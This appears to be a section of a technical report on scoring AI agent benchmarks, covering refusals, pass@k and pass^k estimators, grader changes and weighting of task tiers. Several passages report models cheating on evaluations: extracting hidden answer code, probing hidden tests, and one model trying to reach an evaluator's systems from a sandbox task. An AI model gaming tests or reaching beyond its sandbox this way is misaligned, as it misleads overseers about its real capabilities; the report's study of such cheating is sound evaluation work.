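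Another way around refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. This comes closest to showing what the model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals, but the extra training can change the model in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model scored 0.45. For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher of the two results in its table. This is cautious, but it biases the reported score slightly upward because each result is partly luck.

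Evaluators can also reword their prompts to get fewer refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### How cheating moved an estimate from 11 hours to over 270

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human expert when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

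| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, so the treatment of cheating explains the whole range. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

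Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the best measure of how much work the model completes within the rules. It may understate the model's capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

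UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all five models it examined on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An automated monitor flagged the runs and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

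These rates measure attempted cheating and do not show how much cheating inflated the success rates. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheat has affected them. An agent may search for a forbidden solution, find nothing and then solve the task properly. If an evaluator counted every run with an attempted cheat as a failure, GPT-5.4's success rate could fall by as much as 14.1 percentage points, even if all its successes were genuine.

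In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains that it records separately whether cheating led directly to the solution. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that this happened in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench. UK AISI counted attempts to cheat, whereas CAISI counted successful cheats, so their figures don't show that the models in the American tests were more honest than those in the British ones.

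Evaluators also disagree about what is against the rules. CAISI used to forbid agents on CVE-Bench from looking up further details of a vulnerability online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new rule that lets them download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers do, but still bars ready-made attack code. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI had been allowing it, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they did not.

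Two tests in the GPT-6 Astra card differ on whether an agent succeeds if it exploits a vulnerability other than the intended one. In one ExploitBench task, the model could not exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full credit for this. On ExploitGym, a second AI system checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability, and the attempt fails if it did not.

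CAISI suggests that evaluators discard cheating attempts when they are rare and automatically mark them as failures when they are common. But two agents tested on the same benchmark can then be scored under different rules. An agent with 50% honest successes and 5% cheating would score 52.6% with the cheating discarded, while one with 50% honest successes and 20% cheating would score 50%. Counting successful cheats as failures in every case is simpler. Compared with discarding them, this lowers the score by at most their share of all attempts, so the difference is small when cheating is rare.

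If a task is faulty, the evaluator should remove it. UK AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This is important evidence about the model's behaviour, but failing that task doesn't measure its hacking skill.

### Partial credit or full completion

ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. It divides each task into 16 signs of progress, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. An agent earns a sixteenth of the credit for a task for each sign, pooled over five attempts, and full credit for reaching the final stage. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. On SRE-Bench, where agents work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved only when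 the agent meets all six objectives.

An agent that met five of the six objectives on every SRE-Bench challenge would score 83% with partial credit and 0% without it. An agent that met each objective 90% of the time would score 90% with partial credit but only 53% without it (0.9^6), assuming the objectives are independent. In practice, an agent that meets one objective is probably more likely to meet the others, which would narrow the gap.

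Very different agents can also get the same partial score. An ExploitBench score of 50% could come from an agent that shows eight signs of progress on every vulnerability but never takes control, or from one that takes full control in half the tasks and makes no progress in the rest. A company deciding which software to protect would need to know which kind of agent got the score.

Some scores look like success rates but measure something else. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the percentage of the original training time it saves. A score of 100% would mean the training took no time, and the best human solution scores 72.38%.

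Partial credit is most useful when agents rarely or never finish a task, because it can reveal progress months or years before the first complete success. Full completion is the better main measure for a buyer who can't use a partly finished repair. An evaluator who reports partial scores can easily report the share of full completions too, since the grader has already recorded it.

### When the grader changes

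A change of grader can alter a success rate even if the agent does the same work. SEC-bench Pro tests whether agents can find 183 known vulnerabilities in two JavaScript engines. For the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader, which ran each agent's solution on vulnerable and repaired versions of the software. OpenAI later found that this grader could not accurately determine whether a solution had triggered the intended bug, and that its errors limited how high scores could go. For the GPT-6 Astra card in September, OpenAI added another agent that audits the solution and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the solution from working.

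The new grader is probably better, but SEC-bench Pro scores from July and September are based on different definitions of success. The new grader raises scores where the old one rejected correct solutions and lowers them where the old one accepted solutions that triggered some other bug. OpenAI also adjusted its ExploitBench formula and test software between the two cards, and says the changes raised scores slightly.

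Correcting a grader can change a success rate more than switching to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct solutions by 31 percentage points because its checks were incomplete. Their corrections to CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its content-safety results directly with scores outside the table, because graders and datasets change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to use the same graders and criteria for all models in a comparison, though prompts may differ if the aim is to get the best performance from each model. A developer that has saved its old attempts can regrade them with the new grader, which costs far less than rerunning the agents and shows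 how much of the change in score comes from the grader.

### One main definition, with the alternatives beside it

If an evaluator can treat each of four events as a success, treat it as a failure or leave it out, the same attempts can produce 81 different success rates. An evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick a flattering one. Medical researchers call a similar practice outcome switching. The best protection is to choose one main definition in advance, as ICH requires for trial protocols. ICH gives other analyses less weight and expects researchers to state in the trial report whether they planned each one beforehand.

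No single definition of success suits every reader. A buyer should count refusals as failures, while a safety team may need to count them as successes. Reports should therefore also publish success rates under alternative definitions, which takes almost no extra work because the attempts have already been made. OpenAI does something similar for its health tests, where answers can earn more points simply by being longer. On one of these tests, it lists GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 60.5 after adjusting for length, followed in brackets by the unadjusted 64.1 and the average answer length.

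ICH also expects trial reports to state how often each intercurrent event occurred in each group. Similar counts for agents would let readers recalculate one laboratory's success rate under another's definition, even if the laboratories never agreed on a main definition. For cheating, readers would need both the number of attempts in which the agent tried to cheat and the number in which cheating produced the success.

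A result can be unreliable even when the report names its main definition. METR followed its standard rule for cheating, but applying alternative rules showed that its estimate depended almost entirely on that one. For the tacit knowledge test, the full result fits on one line: 63% with refusals counted as failures, 86% with them left out and 90% with them counted as successes, with 16 of 60 questions refused.

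## Success per attempt, at least once in k, and every time in k

After deciding what counts as a success, an evaluator can estimate three measures for each task from the number of attempts (n) and the number of successes (c). Pass@1 is the success rate per attempt, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

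### From two numbers to three rates

For a single task, pass@1 is simply c/n. For the other two rates, imagine writing the result of each attempt on a card and drawing k of the n cards at random, without putting any back. The number of possible hands is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. A hand has no success in it if all k cards come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such hands. There are C(c, k) hands that consist only of successes. This gives:

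- pass@1 = c/n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is zero when b is larger than a. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages over tasks.

In the invented grid from the start of this report, the agent succeeded in 5, 3, 1 and 0 of five attempts at tasks A, B, C and D. Five attempts make ten pairs. For task B, nine of the ten pairs include at least one success and three consist of two successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. For task C, four of the ten pairs include a success, so pass@2 is 40%. Averaging 100%, 90%, 40% and 0% gives a pass@2 of 57.5% for the whole grid.

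| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |

The formulas are unbiased estimators, meaning that they are right on average. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of k successes is p^k. Any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so these chances apply to each set of k, and averaging over all the sets leaves the expected values unchanged. The formulas work only for k up to n.

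*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the pass@k formula along with Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Chen and colleagues credit an earlier version to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who made exactly k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any of them passed. Results from this special case, n = k, vary a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

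*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that handle customers' requests. These agents have to follow the company's rules every time, whereas a programmer can try several pieces of code and keep the one that passes the tests.

The number of attempts per problem, n, used to estimate published pass@k rates has varied widely. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the developers of the code model StarCoder used 200 attempts for open-source models but 20 for models they accessed over the internet. The results are still comparable when k is the same, because k determines the quantity being estimated and n affects only the precision of the estimate.

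For k = 2, pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1, because 1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p. In the grid, 57.5% + 32.5% = 90%, which is twice the pass@1 of 45%. A reader can use this to check the three figures against each other, or to work out the third from any two.

### The error in the shortcut

With 5 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, the formula above estimates pass^k as 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 8.3%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k instead gives 0.5³ = 12.5%. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, this shortcut samples the attempts with replacement, so it can count the same successful attempt two or three times.

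The unbiased formula's 8.3% is preferable even though 12.5% is exactly right for an agent whose true success probability is 50%, because the evaluator doesn't know that probability. Such an agent gets exactly 5 successes in 10 only about a quarter of the time. With 7 successes the shortcut gives 34.3%, and with 3 it gives 2.7%, so lucky results raise the average by more than unlucky ones lower it. Over many repetitions of the test, the shortcut averages about 16% and the unbiased formula averages 12.5%.

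The corresponding shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, underestimates pass@k on average, and Chen and colleagues warn against it. On the four-task grid, it gives a pass@2 of 55% instead of 57.5%.

### Why nobody can convert an average into pass@k

Applying the shortcut to a whole benchmark's average success rate causes a much larger error. For the four-task grid, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.45)², or about 70%, when the correct value is 57.5%.

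Suppose two agents are tested on ten tasks. The first has a 30% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on three tasks and always fails on the other seven. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but the first has a pass@10 of 97% (1 − 0.7^10) and the second has a pass@10 of 30%. Their order is reversed on pass^10, because the first agent will almost never succeed ten times in a row on any task, while the second does so on 30% of them.

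These two agents are the extreme cases. Let m be the average success probability over all tasks. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. By Jensen's inequality, its average over tasks, which is pass@k, cannot exceed its value at the average, 1 − (1 − m)^k. The two are equal only when every task has the same success probability.

For the lower limit, note that the curve starts at 0 when p = 0 and ends at 1 when p = 1. A concave curve never falls below the straight line between its endpoints, so 1 − (1 − p)^k is at least p for every task. Averaging over tasks shows that pass@k is at least m. When k is 2 or more, it equals m only if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task. The same argument turned upside down applies to pass^k, because p^k curves upward:

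- m ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k
- m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m

These limits hold for the true probabilities, and estimates from a few attempts can stray outside them.

The range of pass@k or pass^k values compatible with a given pass@1 is often too wide to be useful. GPT-5.5's pass@1 of 66.7% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks was compatible with any pass@5 from 66.7% to 99.6%, and the measured value was 90.5%. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61^8). The agent therefore succeeded far more reliably on some tasks than on others, which can't be inferred from the 61% alone.

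Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the chance of succeeding at k requests when each is for a randomly drawn task. If the agent from the invented grid receives two requests, each drawn at random from the four tasks, its chance of succeeding at both is 0.45², or about 20%. If the second request is always for the same task as the first, the chance is the pass^2 of 32.5%. For a company whose customers all want different things, pass^k therefore usually overstates the chance of getting through k requests without a failure.

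### How far apart the rates are in practice

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 planning problems, such as routing freight and scheduling staff. It ran one agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Claude Code scaffold, three times on each problem.

| Difficulty | Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Tasks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% | 14, 5, 6, 7 |
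| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% | 23, 7, 5, 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% | 23, 9, 1, 1 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. On the hard tasks, 13.7% of 102 attempts is 14 successes. The agent solved 11 tasks at least once and one task all three times, so the other 10 solved tasks account for 11 successes. It must have solved nine of those tasks once and one twice. This calculation works for any test with three attempts per task, but with more attempts the three rates no longer determine the counts.

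The agent's success rate was 1.7 times as high on easy tasks as on hard ones when measured by pass@3, 2.9 times as high by pass@1, and 7.4 times as high by pass^3. The agent succeeded in only one of three runs on most of the hard tasks it solved. The runs may look a little more alike than they should, because Li and colleagues chose the third run for its similarity to the results in their main table.

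Small differences in pass@1 can become large ones when the agent has to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The models made six attempts per question. They had no tools, so this is a test of models rather than agents, but the estimators are the same.

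| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

"Family pass@4" is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16, four for each question in the family, and could easily be mistaken for pass@4. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are correct. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

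Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family rates a "reliability gap", but only part of it comes from models answering the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The share is larger for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 and pass^4 on single questions differ by only 0.4 points. Most of its 7.6-point family gap must therefore come from questions it consistently fails.

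The 92.4% is also weak evidence about ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People made mistakes on these questions too. Four people answered the original question in each family, and all four were right in 86 of the 136 families.

Requiring 16 successes also increases the effect of how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its pass@1 by 1.6 points and its family pass^4 by 4.4 points, from 63.0% to 67.4%.

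Pass@k can also hide a loss of consistency. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each task and deliberately made some of their tools fail. Pass@3 stayed fairly stable, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. The agents could usually still complete a task at least once in three attempts, but they completed it all three times less often.

In the main results of *Claw-Eval*, without the tool failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 (70.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score (81.4%). The leaders could differ because pass^3 requires all three attempts to pass, which rewards consistency, or because the average score gives partial credit, whereas an attempt passes only if it scores above 0.75.

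Comparing pass@k at several values of k can show what kind of progress a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its pass@1 rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But its pass@5 showed no statistically significant change, and its pass@20 barely changed. The training seems mainly to have made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already solve.

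### Figures that look like pass@k

The percentage of tasks **solved at least once in n attempts** equals the pass@k estimate with k = n, so it means little without n. The wording can be even more misleading for a single task. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.5 "cracks" a full network attack simulation, which the model completed in 2 of 10 attempts. Its estimated pass@1 is 20%, its pass@5 is 78% and its pass@10 is 100%.

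The **best of k whole runs** is the highest score from running the entire benchmark k times. In the invented grid, the fourth run was the best. It solved three of the four tasks, which happens to match the pass@5 of 75%. If the single success on task C had come in the third run instead, the best run would have scored 50%, and pass@5 would still be 75%. The best run can't score higher than the share of tasks solved at least once in the same runs.

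In a **majority vote**, the evaluator collects k answers and grades only the most common one. Reports often call this cons@k or maj@k. It suits questions with short answers, but tasks such as program repair often have no most common answer, because even two correct repairs may share no lines. If all wrong answers to a question are identical, a vote among three attempts raises a 60% success rate to 65% and lowers a 20% rate to 10%. Pass@3 would be 94% for the 60% rate and 49% for the 20% rate. Voting helps with questions the model usually gets right, while pass@k gives full credit for a correct answer even if it loses the vote.

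Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. In their experiments, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose the answer, and 44.5% when they chose the one with the highest average probability per token under the model. A user without the tests who chose by probability would have gained 6.8 points from the 99 extra attempts, about a sixth of the gain measured by pass@100.

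Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes attempts more varied, and so makes it more likely that at least one is right. If a developer reports each rate at its best temperature, the two figures describe different set-ups, and a user who runs the model at a single temperature won't get both.

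**Partial credit pooled over attempts.** ExploitBench's score, Cap Percent, is the share of 16 signs of progress that appear in at least one of five attempts. If one attempt shows four signs and another shows four different ones, the pooled score is 50%, although each attempt alone reached only 25%. This is like computing pass@5 separately for each sign. The average over attempts and the score of the best single attempt would both be lower.

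OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5's score on hacking puzzles fits more than one of these measures. OpenAI reported pass@12 "over the best set" of 16 attempts. If the agent solved a puzzle once in 16 attempts, the standard formula gives 1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12), or 75%. But if "the best set" means the set of 12 attempts with the most successes, the puzzle scores 100%, and the overall figure is the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. With two successes, the standard formula already gives 95%, so the ambiguity matters mainly for puzzles the agent solved only once.

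The other description, of the program analysis test SRE-Bench, defines "pass@4" as the maximum accuracy of any trial. This could mean counting a challenge as solved if any of four trials succeeds, which is pass@4, or taking the best score from four runs through the whole benchmark. For an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of ten challenges, the first method gives an average score of 94% and the second about 66%. On a longer benchmark, the second would be closer to 50% because scores would vary less between runs.

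### Estimating pass@k for more attempts than anyone made

An attacker might make a thousand attempts at a task that an evaluator tried ten times. The standard formula works only when k is no larger than n, the number of attempts the evaluator made, so any estimate for a larger k requires an assumption about how success probabilities vary between tasks.

Two agents can have the same expected results over two attempts per task but very different pass@50 rates. Suppose a hypothetical agent X has a 40% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, while agent Y has a 60% chance on a fifth of the tasks and a 10% chance on the others. With two attempts per task, each agent is expected to succeed twice on 8% of tasks and exactly once on 24%, so both have a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@2 of 32%. However, agent X has a pass@50 of 50%, while agent Y has a pass@50 of 99.6%.

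With n attempts per task, an evaluator can determine pass@k only up to k = n. Extending that range requires more attempts per task, so adding tasks with two attempts each does not help. The uncertainty at larger k comes mainly from tasks the agent has not yet solved, such as task D in the invented grid. After five failures, an evaluator cannot tell whether the task is impossible for the agent or has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and pass@100 depends heavily on which it is.

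Evaluators can fit a smooth curve to the tasks' success rates and use it to estimate pass@k at a larger k. The estimate may be good enough for a modest extension, such as from 10 attempts to 15. But agents X and Y would produce the same curve from two attempts per task, so a close fit to the data is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Milletarì and Kundu point to a work on these limits, Dewasurendra (2026), whose title begins "Extrapolation is an assumption".

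Real retries may also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker who reads the log of a failed attempt and adds a hint to the next one may do considerably better than pass@k predicts.

Milletarì and Kundu also describe a Bayesian method that Hariri and colleagues (2026) proposed for ranking models in place of pass@k. It estimates the underlying success probabilities and gives a range of plausible values for each. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, an assumption made before the test about which probabilities are plausible, and updates it with the results. With the simplest prior, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and the estimate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

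For task A, with five successes in five attempts, this gives 86% instead of 100%. The chance that the next five attempts all succeed is 55%, whereas the standard pass^5 is 100%. The Bayesian answer is more believable, since an agent that fails one attempt in ten will quite often succeed five times in a row. When every task gets the same number of attempts, this simple version ranks agents in the same order as pass@1, so its main benefit is a better account of the uncertainty.

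When attempts are few, however, the prior strongly influences the estimate. For task D, the same prior implies a 94% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts, even though the agent has never solved the task. An evaluator who suspects that some tasks are impossible for the agent would reject that prior and get a much lower figure. Bayesian methods still need an assumption to extrapolate beyond n, but they make it easier to see and vary.

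### Choosing a rate and publishing the counts

| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| How often will one attempt succeed? | pass@1 |
| Will someone who can try k times and recognize a success get one? | pass@k |
| Will the same request succeed k times in a row? | pass^k |
| Will k requests for randomly chosen tasks all succeed? | pass@1 to the power k |
| How good is the one answer a user receives after k attempts? | Success rate of the answer the system selects |
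| Has the agent ever completed this task? | Successes and attempts for that task |

The k in pass@k and pass^k should match the number of attempts in the situation the reader cares about. Pass^4 is a sensible measure for a job that runs four times a month and must succeed every time, but it is too lenient for one that runs every hour.

Evaluators rarely know all the situations their readers have in mind, so the most useful results to publish are the numbers of successes and attempts for each task. For the invented grid, these are 5/5, 3/5, 1/5 and 0/5. Readers can use these counts to compute pass@1, as well as pass@k and pass^k for any k up to five, and can apply whichever Bayesian prior they prefer. If some tasks had fewer attempts than others, the largest k that readers can use for the whole benchmark is the smallest number of attempts on any task.

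A developer that wants to keep dangerous tasks secret can publish how many tasks had each number of successes. For the hard tasks in *ORAgentBench*, these counts are 23, 9, 1 and 1. Readers can calculate all three rates from the counts, but they cannot compare two agents task by task.

Some measures that resemble pass@k cannot be calculated from success counts alone. The score of the best whole run depends on which successes occurred in the same run, and a majority vote depends on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Pooled partial credit requires a record of which objectives each attempt met. A report that uses one of these measures should give it a name other than pass@k and show the pass@1 from the same attempts beside it.

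## Averaging over tasks, difficulty tiers and subsets

Once each task has a success rate, the evaluator averages the rates over the benchmark. If the benchmark sorts its tasks into categories or difficulty tiers, as many do, the evaluator can average in two ways. A weighted mean counts every task equally, so a large group matters more than a small one. An unweighted mean averages the success rates of the groups, so a group of three tasks counts as much as a group of fourteen.

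### One set of results, two averages

Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test with 22 hacking challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems. The targets are runtimes (which execute programs), parsers (which read files) and egress proxies (which control outgoing network traffic).

| Category | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 5 | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |
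| Parsers | 14 | 5 (35.7%) | 0 |
| Egress proxies | 3 | 1 (33.3%) | 0 |
| Weighted mean | 22 | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Unweighted mean of the categories | | 49.7% | 6.7% |

For groups with n₁, n₂, … tasks and success rates p₁, p₂, …, the two formulas are:

- weighted mean = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …)/(n₁ + n₂ + …)
- unweighted mean = (p₁ + p₂ + …)/(number of groups)

The weighted mean minus the unweighted mean equals the covariance between group size and success rate, divided by the average group size. The two means are therefore equal if all groups are the same size. The weighted mean is lower if the agent does worse on the larger groups, as GPT-6 Astra did on parsers. The difference is often a few percentage points. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GPT-5.4 Mini on SkillsBench, which has eight categories of professional tasks. The model's overall pass rate is 34.5%, but the unweighted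 mean of its eight category rates is 37.1%.

An unweighted mean is very sensitive to results in small groups. One more success against an egress proxy would raise GPT-6 Astra's unweighted mean by 11 points, while one more against a parser would raise it by 2.4. Either success would raise the weighted mean by 4.5 points.

The effect is larger on FrontierCyber, where Irregular reports a success rate for each difficulty tier. The table is based on the assumption that these rates, like the totals, are shares of challenges solved.

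| Tier | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted mean, 226 challenges | 38% | 15% |
| Unweighted mean of the four tiers | 33% | 11.5% |

The seven Elite challenges are 3% of the benchmark but carry a quarter of the weight in the unweighted mean. Removing them would raise GPT-6 Astra's weighted mean by about one point, to 39%, and its unweighted mean by eleven points, to 44%, making the unweighted mean the higher of the two.

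An unweighted mean also depends on where the boundaries between tiers fall. In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it, from features such as the programming language and how closely security researchers have already examined the software. These predictions were only partly right, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) instead sorts questions into three equal-sized levels by how well a group of language models answered them. The equal sizes make the two means identical, but using a different group of models might have placed some questions in other levels.

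### Choosing the weights

The weighted mean suits a reader whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks, but that mix often depends on how the developers happened to collect them. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 Django tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and only one from Flask, another web framework. Weighting the 12 projects equally would hardly be better, because the single Flask task would then count as much as all 231 Django tasks together.

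Readers can also choose their own weights. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) uses direct standardization, which averages the groups' success rates, weighting each by that group's share of the work the reader cares about. If half of a company's systems resemble the Easy targets in FrontierCyber and half resemble the Medium ones, the weighted rates are 46.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This calculation needs the success rate for each tier, so a total such as "86 of 226" is not enough. In a simulation where Huang knew the correct answer, standardization reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points.

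Changing the weights changes the score more often than it changes which agent is ahead. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in every Sandbox Bench category, so it would lead under any weights. When the order varies between groups, we can calculate the weights at which the lead changes. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and agent A leads agent B by 5 points on the easy tasks but trails by 10 on the hard ones. Agent A then leads by 2 points overall (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10). Its lead disappears once hard tasks make up a third of the total, so agent B would score higher for a reader whose work is 40% hard tasks.

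Huang compared all 45 pairs of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. Only one comparison depended materially on the weights, and five had a clear winner. The other 39 had no clear winner, mostly because of sampling error, which matters for any benchmark with few tasks.

### How an agent can lead in every tier and trail overall

The choice of weights matters much more when two agents attempted different tasks. In this invented example, agent X attempted mostly hard tasks in one report, and agent Y attempted mostly easy ones in another.

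| Tier | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All tasks | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Agent X is 10 points better in both tiers but 20 points worse overall, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the statistician Colin Blyth gave the paradox that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

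The paradox can occur only when the two agents are tested on different mixes of tasks. If both are tested on the same mix, agent X's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads in the two tiers, so it must be positive. With half easy and half hard tasks, agent X scores 65% and agent Y 55%. Any other shared mix also gives agent X a 10-point lead.

Developers change the mix of tasks they report. OpenAI used to report capture-the-flag results at high-school, collegiate and professional level, but by the GPT-5.5 card it reported only the professional level, because models had become so capable. OpenAI kept the levels separate, which avoids the paradox. If another laboratory pooled all three levels, a weaker agent could easily score higher than GPT-5.5 did on the professional level alone.

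A shared mix doesn't settle every comparison. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* gives an example of two models whose ranking changes with question difficulty. Which model is better then depends on which questions matter to the reader, so a report should show results for each difficulty level separately.

### How much omitted tasks can change a score

Suppose an evaluator leaves out a share m of the tasks, and the agent scores s on the rest. If it would have scored u on the omitted tasks, its score on the full benchmark is (1 − m)s + mu. We don't know u, but it must be between 0 and 1, so:

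(1 − m)s ≤ full score ≤ (1 − m)s + m

If a fraction m of the tasks is missing and an agent scores s on the rest, its full score can be lower than s by up to ms or higher by up to m(1 − s). This range is always m wide, but it is centred on s only when s is 0.5. When s is above 0.5, the missing tasks can lower the score by more than they can raise it.

OpenAI ran CVE-Bench on 34 of its 40 tasks, so m, the share of tasks left out, is 15%. An agent that scored 80% on those 34 tasks would score between 68% and 83% on all 40. The cautious figure to quote is the lower limit for a product's quality, but the upper limit for a dangerous capability such as hacking.

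The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks. With m at 4.6%, the score on all 500 would be between 71.5% and 76.1%. If a competitor had scored 74% on the full benchmark, nobody could tell from the two percentages which model was better. (No whole number of successes out of 477 gives 74.9%, so the score is presumably an average over several runs.)

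OpenAI itself calculated the lower limit for GPT-4.1, an earlier model whose test also omitted 23 tasks. Its score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if all the omitted tasks count as failures. The upper limit, if they all count as successes, would be 56.7%.

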